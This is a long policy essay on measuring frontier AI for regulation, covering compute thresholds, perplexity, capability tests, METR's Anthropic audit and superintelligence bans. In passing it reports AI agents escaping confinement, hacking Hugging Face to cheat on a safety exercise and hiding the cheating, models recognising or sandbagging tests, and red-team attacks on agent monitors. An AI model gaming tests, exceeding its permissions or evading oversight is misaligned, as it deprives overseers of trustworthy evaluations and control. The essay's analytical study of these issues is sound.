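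Many of these critics accept that the government sometimes needs to stop a dangerous release. Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should have this power, as long as it came with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge a restriction in court.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of hacking abilities could help hackers. But secrecy also removes much of the test's benefit. Even if the classified test is very accurate and the NSA applies it fairly, a developer whose model the government holds back would have trouble finding out whether the model had failed the test or the company had fallen out of favour.

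## Computing power as the legal trigger for frontier AI rules

The Trump administration kept its test for powerful AI models secret, but the European Union, California and New York wrote thresholds into their laws based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers have extra duties when a model passes 10^25 operations in the EU or 10^26 in the two states.

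Legislators worried about models that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, but had no dependable way to identify those models in advance. Training compute is a proxy for that danger, as key length was for the strength of encryption in the 1990s.

### Why legislators count operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to decide how many chips to use and for how long. For example, 20,000 chips running for 60 days, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations in total. An inspector could check that figure against rental invoices and electricity bills without seeing the model. Nobody can test for dangerous abilities until the model exists, and even then the tests may miss some.

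The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing-power threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, so the Commission can hear about a model before it is finished.

Compute also appeals to legislators because general-purpose models have little else in common. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that an evaluator can check a program built for one task against known right answers. A general-purpose model might write a children's story, a contract or software, and each use has its own risks. The features these uses share tend to be technical, such as compute and model size. These are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm, so Wang and colleagues want regulators to use them sparingly and focus on particular uses and their effects.

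Regulating how a model is used works well for hiring or lending, where a regulator can find the company that used the model and examine its decisions. It works less well for a model that could help any of its users attack a hospital's computers, because the damage may be done before a regulator sees the misuse. Legislators who worry about such models therefore have a reason to want a trigger that applies to the model itself.

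### The lines in Europe, California and New York

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had borrowed the higher number.

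| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Second test | the Commission can add models below the line or excuse models above it | the heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report incidents | publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents | publish a safety framework, report incidents |
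| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In the EU, developers of all general-purpose models must document them, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which triggers the heavier duties in the table. The developer can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users.

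New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The June version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, as well as cheaper ones made by distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The amended law uses the developer's revenue instead of the training cost to determine coverage. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the various frameworks and finds that they agree on much of how to govern these models but differ on which models and companies to cover.

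### One model on both sides

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

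Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's. To reach 10^26 with a model of this size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

The table compares Llama with DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, and with an invented larger model.

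| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | no | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| Invented model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | yes | yes |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. An inspector who put the total into the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

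### Capable models below the line

DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it ran, even though V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the computation. V3 therefore falls below the EU's computing threshold and Llama 3.1 405B falls above it, although V3 is slightly more capable.

The same thing seems to be happening among the most advanced models. In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities", were trained with no more than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the disclosure and a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes training after the initial stage. So most of Anthropic's releases that year were apparently not "frontier models" as SB 53 defines the term.

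Anthropic probably can't escape the law this way. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and another commenter guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But SB 53's requirement to publish a report with each new model would not apply to models below the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still cover many of them, though Anthropic said that in many cases its models had used "considerably less" than 10^26. backslashN thinks the figures are also bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

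In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so a badly placed threshold does less harm, which helps reconcile Newsom's two decisions.

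### Harmless models above it, and training the count undervalues

The threshold also covers models that have little to do with its purpose. A company that repeated Llama's 2024 training run today would get a model far behind the current frontier, but would still have to notify the Commission and either take on the EU's heaviest duties or argue for an exemption. The burden of this error is fairly small, because the company has to do tests and paperwork but can still release the model. A ban with the same trigger would be much harder to defend.

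Computation after pretraining, the initial stage of training, causes a different problem. Developers now put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Both SB 53 and the AI Act count the operations used for this toward a model's total. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model far more, or far less, than one used for pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

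Neither law counts the computation a model uses when it answers questions, although many models solve harder problems if they can reason for longer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If Llama 3.1 405B wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning about one question, it would use 8.1 × 10^16 operations, or about two billionths of its training compute. Adding that to the total would make no practical difference to whether the model exceeded the threshold.

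### Governance misspecification

*The governance misspecification problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, calls this kind of failure governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The term "misspecification" comes from AI research. In one example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race. The program learned to score more by driving in circles, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats.

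The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the American limit on supercomputer exports, which the government imposed to keep the machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and repeatedly raised the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
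|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The limit rose more than 400-fold in nine years. A worse problem by the late 1990s was that people could link many cheap computers, each legal to export, into a cluster faster than most supercomputers. The government still used MTOPS until 2006.

*The governance misspecification problem* predicts that a compute threshold for AI that fits well at first will soon include models that no longer matter and miss some that do. Chips get cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. Training methods also improve, so models below the threshold become more capable. Between 2017 and 2021, for instance, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

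The article suggests that legislators write a rule's purpose into its text, review the rule often and let agencies update it quickly. The EU has done more of this than California. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

Even with fast updates, raising the compute threshold would exempt outdated models but also more efficient ones, while lowering it would cover both. Choosing the right threshold also requires knowing which models are dangerous, so better capability tests would help even a legislature that kept compute as its trigger.

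### What prompted the revisions

Most of the revisions since 2025 had other causes. An Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable proxy for whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of what its models can do. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines made the rule more precise about who had done the computing. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

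The federal government came closest to replacing compute with a more precise measure through the classified test of hacking abilities in Trump's June 2026 order. But Trump had revoked Biden's compute threshold more than a year earlier, when no such test existed, so he can't have revoked it because a better test was available.

In California, incidents did more than tests to change the debate. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state decided that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The duty to report depends on the incident's severity as well as the model's size, so a lower compute threshold might not have made the incident reportable.

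California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed in September, cites both AI agents that defeated companies' security measures and apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to make bioweapons. The resulting recommendations, which the state released in November and described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input.

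These are only recommendations, but they would make California's rules broader. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group the Carnegie Endowment convened, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI's risks that could improve later laws. After a year of evidence, much of it alarming, the state's first response is to propose covering more companies and giving itself stronger powers. Knowing more makes a government less restrictive only if the findings are reassuring, a condition that supporters of better measurement tend to overlook.

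### Perplexity as a rival measure

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed judging models by how well they predict text. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and raising that probability to 1/2 would lower its perplexity to 2.

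Pachocki published figures for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. In an analysis for the evaluation group METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. On the usual definition, perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14%. A count of operations alone would not have shown how quickly the models were improving.

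On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would need safeguards in place before each step up, and the suggested yardstick is Pachocki's.

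Perplexity corrects the error that let DeepSeek-V3 fall below the EU's compute threshold, because an efficient model gets the same score as one trained with more compute if it predicts text equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a commenter from METR who thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of recent progress comes from greater efficiency.

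Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, praised loss as a research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. Under a limit on loss, GPT-4o and o3 would count as about equal. Such a limit would also give companies a reason to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems. Lorica also reports Anthropic's objection that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train their models.

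A company close to a limit on loss might also try to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. If the test text was computer code, for example, the company could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. Keeping the test text secret would make this harder, but someone independent would have to hold it. Companies would also have to agree on units, because models divide text into tokens of different lengths and longer tokens are usually harder to predict.

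| | Training compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient pretraining | missed | captured |
| Reinforcement learning | operations counted, but not what they achieve | missed |
| Longer reasoning when answering | missed | missed |
| Available before training ends | yes, from the company's plans | only as a forecast |
| How an outsider could check it | business records | access to the model and a protected test text |

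Perplexity is a finer measure of pretraining, but it is still a proxy for danger. It is worse than SB 53's operation count in one respect, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. It would probably work best alongside compute, where it could identify efficient models that an operation count misses. Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements.

OpenAI also proposes using the measure for a different purpose than the law uses compute. In California, a developer that crosses 10^26 operations has to publish and report more, whereas OpenAI's proposal would forbid crossing a limit without adequate safeguards. A mistake in the measure would then do much more harm, either by holding back a harmless model or by letting a dangerous one through. For now the limits would be voluntary, and they would restrict the models of the same competing companies that are discussing how to measure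 them.

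## Capability tests, audits and proposals to ban superintelligence

Training compute and perplexity are indirect signs that an AI model may be dangerous. A capability evaluation tests directly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice plan a biological attack. A law based on such tests could exempt a harmless model regardless of how much compute was used to train it, which is what supporters of targeted AI rules want.

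Current tests can often prove that a model is dangerous, but they are much worse at proving that one is safe, which a law exempting safe models would require.

### Why passing a test proves less than failing it

An evaluator starts with a feared outcome, such as an attack on a power company, and breaks it down into tasks that an expert or a computer can grade. The evaluator then tries to get the model's best performance on those tasks, a step called elicitation. This may involve giving the model software tools, allowing it many attempts, or using a version that its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Finally, the evaluator compares the score with a threshold.

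A model that breaks into a realistic test network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had poor tools or too few attempts. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a dangerous task has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, yet an attacker who uses it to try 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed. After 100 straight failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

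This calculation assumes that the model performs as well as it can on the test. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 200 of which have a dangerous ability, and the test catches 180 of those without flagging any harmless ones. Of the 820 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4%. If half of the 180 had recognised the test and hidden their ability, 110 of the 910 models that passed would be dangerous, or 12%. Precision is 100% in both cases, but a model that passes is about five times as likely to be dangerous in the second. If a law uses tests to clear models, missed cases therefore matter at least as much as precision.

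### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them to identify which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

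Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, even if the model doesn't cheat. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. The experiment examined conduct rather than dangerous abilities, so it doesn't prove that models hide what they can do.

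By 2026 some models were cheating to get higher scores. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to look for answers to an assignment in a safety exercise. They also tried to hide the cheating. A score obtained this way would be a poor measure of the skill being tested, although the break-in showed that the agents could hack, which is a more worrying skill.

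Testing AI agents can endanger people outside the test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An evaluator could reduce the danger by cutting the model off from the internet, but that would make the test less realistic and probably easier for the model to recognise as a test.

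Evaluators also run out of difficult tasks. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The longest task in its set took 30 hours, so Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expected Anthropic's Mythos model to score off the scale. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models were getting nearly the highest possible scores on all its tests of whether a model could do AI research. A critic quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, complained that this left very little evidence to rule out a sudden acceleration in AI research.

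A company without a hard enough test may survey its staff instead, which is a poor substitute. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

### The measurement trap

Gasser and co-authors published the most general version of these worries in Issues in Science and Technology. They describe a "measurement trap," in which people start to pursue a measure for its own sake and it stops tracking what it was meant to track. Their example of deliberate cheating is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust until the test ended. They think AI is worse because a model can learn to perform for the test without anyone telling it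 to.

A model doesn't normally learn permanently from taking a test, so the claim that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is happening goes too far. The adaptation comes later, when a developer trains on similar tasks or picks the version with the best score. An evaluator can therefore slow it by keeping the tasks secret.

The Volkswagen case also offers some hope, because researchers exposed the cheating by measuring cars' exhaust on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor models after release, but Gasser and co-authors cite a March 2026 NIST report that found developers and regulators put far more effort into testing them before release.

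They want regulators to use several measures instead of one overall score, and to give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that it expires unless someone shows it still works. This is sensible advice for a regulator that uses tests to learn about models, but it is harder to follow when a test decides whether a company may sell a product, because legislators must also say what happens after the test expires. Allowing models by default may let dangerous ones through, while banning them by default turns the targeted rule into a blanket one until somebody writes a new test.

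### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic faced a similar choice in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its safety policy required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not determined whether the model crossed this threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

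Here an imprecise test led to precaution, but not to a ban. Anthropic released the model with better protection against theft and with classifiers that blocked a narrow set of dangerous conversations. It could do this while still unsure about the model because the classifiers gave it a second detection tool, which worked on individual requests. A regulator that could only allow or forbid the model would have had a much harder decision.

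The outcome also depended on the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy put it on the developer, so inconclusive evidence counted against the model. If the policy had required proof that the model was dangerous, Anthropic could have released the model with its ordinary safeguards after the same trial.

### What METR found at Anthropic

An audit can examine evidence that testing a finished model does not provide. METR's audit of Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of the most thorough so far, looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company that automates its research could produce dangerous models faster than outsiders can assess them.

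METR spent 11 weeks on the audit, from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the auditors' sources, which included about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models. They did not try those models themselves and had not asked to, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

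Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, and the result depends heavily on how METR analysed the index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
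|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a much larger effect, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who sets up experiments much faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the experiments may fail.

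Suppose a law required extra safeguards once AI progress reached twice its earlier rate. The main analysis of the index would put Anthropic just below that threshold, but the confidence interval includes values above and below it. Neither the government nor Anthropic could prove whether the company had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's reporting shows how much can depend on a small difference in an estimate. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July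 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What the auditors could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence the auditors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say where a redaction mattered to its findings but could not reveal what the redaction covered. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement when they assess the main conclusion.

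Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions on those grounds but admitted that they made the audit harder to check. The argument is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the audit was investigating. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, and a government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could still see it.

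Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. The auditors took no payment, though they used free access to Anthropic's models. They disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from the company, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny them access in future.

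In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) gives the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. Six researchers get company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic's power to redact under these terms seems narrower than the right to remove anything non-public.

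Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its inspectors away. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. A British rule that depended on the institute's tests would therefore need a legal right of access as well as good tests.

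Other companies have let auditors examine their models, with restrictions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed METR to test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for a joint report, then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

Audits seem to share the main weakness of capability tests, which is that they are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026 in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Finding none would have been only weak evidence that the systems were secure.

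### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Some people go further and want governments to forbid the most powerful AI altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The ban would be lifted only once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), which would halt the construction of new AI data centres, quotes these conditions.

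Better tests could help meet the first condition, but they could not meet the second on their own, because people might believe the result of a safety test and still not want the technology.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal ban on superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, describes a bill that would make the ban permanent and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, says the pause would last until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

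The pause is a blanket rule that fits the measurement claim fairly well, because it would end once the government could review models individually. The permanent ban is closer to a targeted rule, at least in intention, because it would apply only to superintelligent systems. Somebody would therefore have to decide which systems count as superintelligent.

The summary gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The second covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This second definition is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence and might include models already on sale. It would also require evaluators to estimate what a model could do after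 someone had modified it.

The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. Sanders and Casar's summary lists that ability and unauthorised cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities that the new agency would make companies remove. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was an unauthorised cyberattack, so a strict reading of the bill could cover current models. A supporter would reply that the bill is meant to cover early signs, because waiting for a complete superintelligence could be too late.

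A breach of the permanent ban would be hard to prove. To imprison an engineer, a prosecutor would have to prove to a jury that a model was as capable as people across many fields, and the defence could dispute every benchmark. The pause would probably be easier to enforce, at least while the most advanced models still need huge data centres.

Reason reported that in November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. For that ban, legislators would also have to draw a line, by deciding how much help from AI counts as AI improving itself. METR thought AI was causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, but that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

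### Objections that no test would answer

Many supporters of a ban would still want one if evaluators had perfect tests, because knowing what a system does doesn't mean the public has consented to it. Their main objection is that a few companies are making a decision that belongs to everyone. The data-centre bill quotes a 2023 open letter's argument that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

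Greater control over AI could even strengthen this objection. An evaluator's proof that a superintelligent system would obey its owner perfectly would reassure people who fear rogue AI but give those who fear what Sanders calls "AI oligarchs" more reason to worry. A reliable, obedient system could also replace a great many workers, and evaluators cannot decide how society should share the gains.

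Supporters of a ban also argue that even an excellent test might come too late. Evaluators can test a superintelligent system only after somebody has built it, and the first serious mistake could be irreversible. A model may also be dangerous inside a company before its release, a point METR made in January 2025 when it argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI's risks. Better forecasts of what a planned model will be able to do would weaken this argument, so it depends partly on measurement.

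A ban would prevent whatever benefits superintelligence could bring, and an American ban alone would leave other countries free to continue. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but those agreements would face the same problem of definition, with less trust between the parties.

### Anthropic's alternative

In October 2026, Politico published a very different bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of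 that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is.

| Policy or proposal | What someone has to show | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, as applied to Claude Opus 4 | the developer must rule out a dangerous ability | the model gets stricter safeguards |
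| Anthropic's draft bill | the government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk | the model stays available |
| October 2025 statement | scientists must broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe, and the public must support it | the ban stays |

Anthropic's draft would have set a much higher standard for the government than the company had set for itself. The two are not quite comparable, because blocking a model is more drastic than adding safeguards. Involving a court also makes sense, because the June order against Anthropic showed that officials can withdraw a model in an evening without publishing their evidence. But the requirement that a danger be "imminent" is hard to meet. METR's estimate of 1.3 to 3 times would hardly satisfy it, and a danger that builds up over several generations of models might not look imminent until it was too late to act.

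### Rules that nobody can check

Most governments have no leading AI company to inspect. Schwab and her co-authors studied the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood in July 2026. If weak detection usually led to bans, we would expect these governments to have written many bans.

Policymakers have mostly written narrow rules that they may be unable to enforce. Schwab and colleagues found that 56% of 127 prohibitions do not say who would detect a breach, and none sets a capability threshold. The prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what the AI can do, so officials usually have to wait until someone has caused harm to act. Only 22% of all the provisions in the study are legally binding.

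This fits the bottom row of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which detection is so weak that no rule works. It also suggests that a government can use a targeted rule to avoid a difficult decision. It can prohibit the harmful use of AI without upsetting many voters or companies, and leave for later the question of how to detect that use.

Many of these governments are building bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none of these have the power to act on what they find. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A better test would give these bodies more to report, but they would still need a law that attached consequences to the results.

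### When a ban blocks the test

Making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in Britain, so a tester who got an image generator to produce them could be committing that crime. The law therefore made it hard for developers and child-protection groups to check a model before criminals used it.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI companies and organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test, under strict conditions, whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. The images would remain illegal for everyone else. The same bill included a new offence of possessing AI tools designed to make such images, and authorised testing could help show which tools can make them.

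Here the blanket rule came first and kept testers from developing a detection tool, which reverses the order in the measurement claim. The government could fix this with a small exception because hardly anyone wanted to legalise the images themselves. A ban on superintelligence would need a similar exception to let researchers study dangerous abilities and learn to detect them. That exception would be much harder to write, because building a superintelligent system to test it would itself create the danger.

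## Watermarks, AI-text detectors and labelling rules

Capability tests examine an AI model, while provenance tools examine a finished text, picture or video for evidence of where it came from. A good provenance tool could let a school punish only the students who handed in a chatbot's essay, or let a government require labels only on deceptive fakes. Some of these tools are now very precise, but they detect whether AI was involved, while most rules depend on other questions, like whether somebody was deceived, gave consent or understood their own work.

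### Watermarks, signed records and style detectors

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and it normally uses a random number to choose. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarking system replaces this random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether the words fit it.

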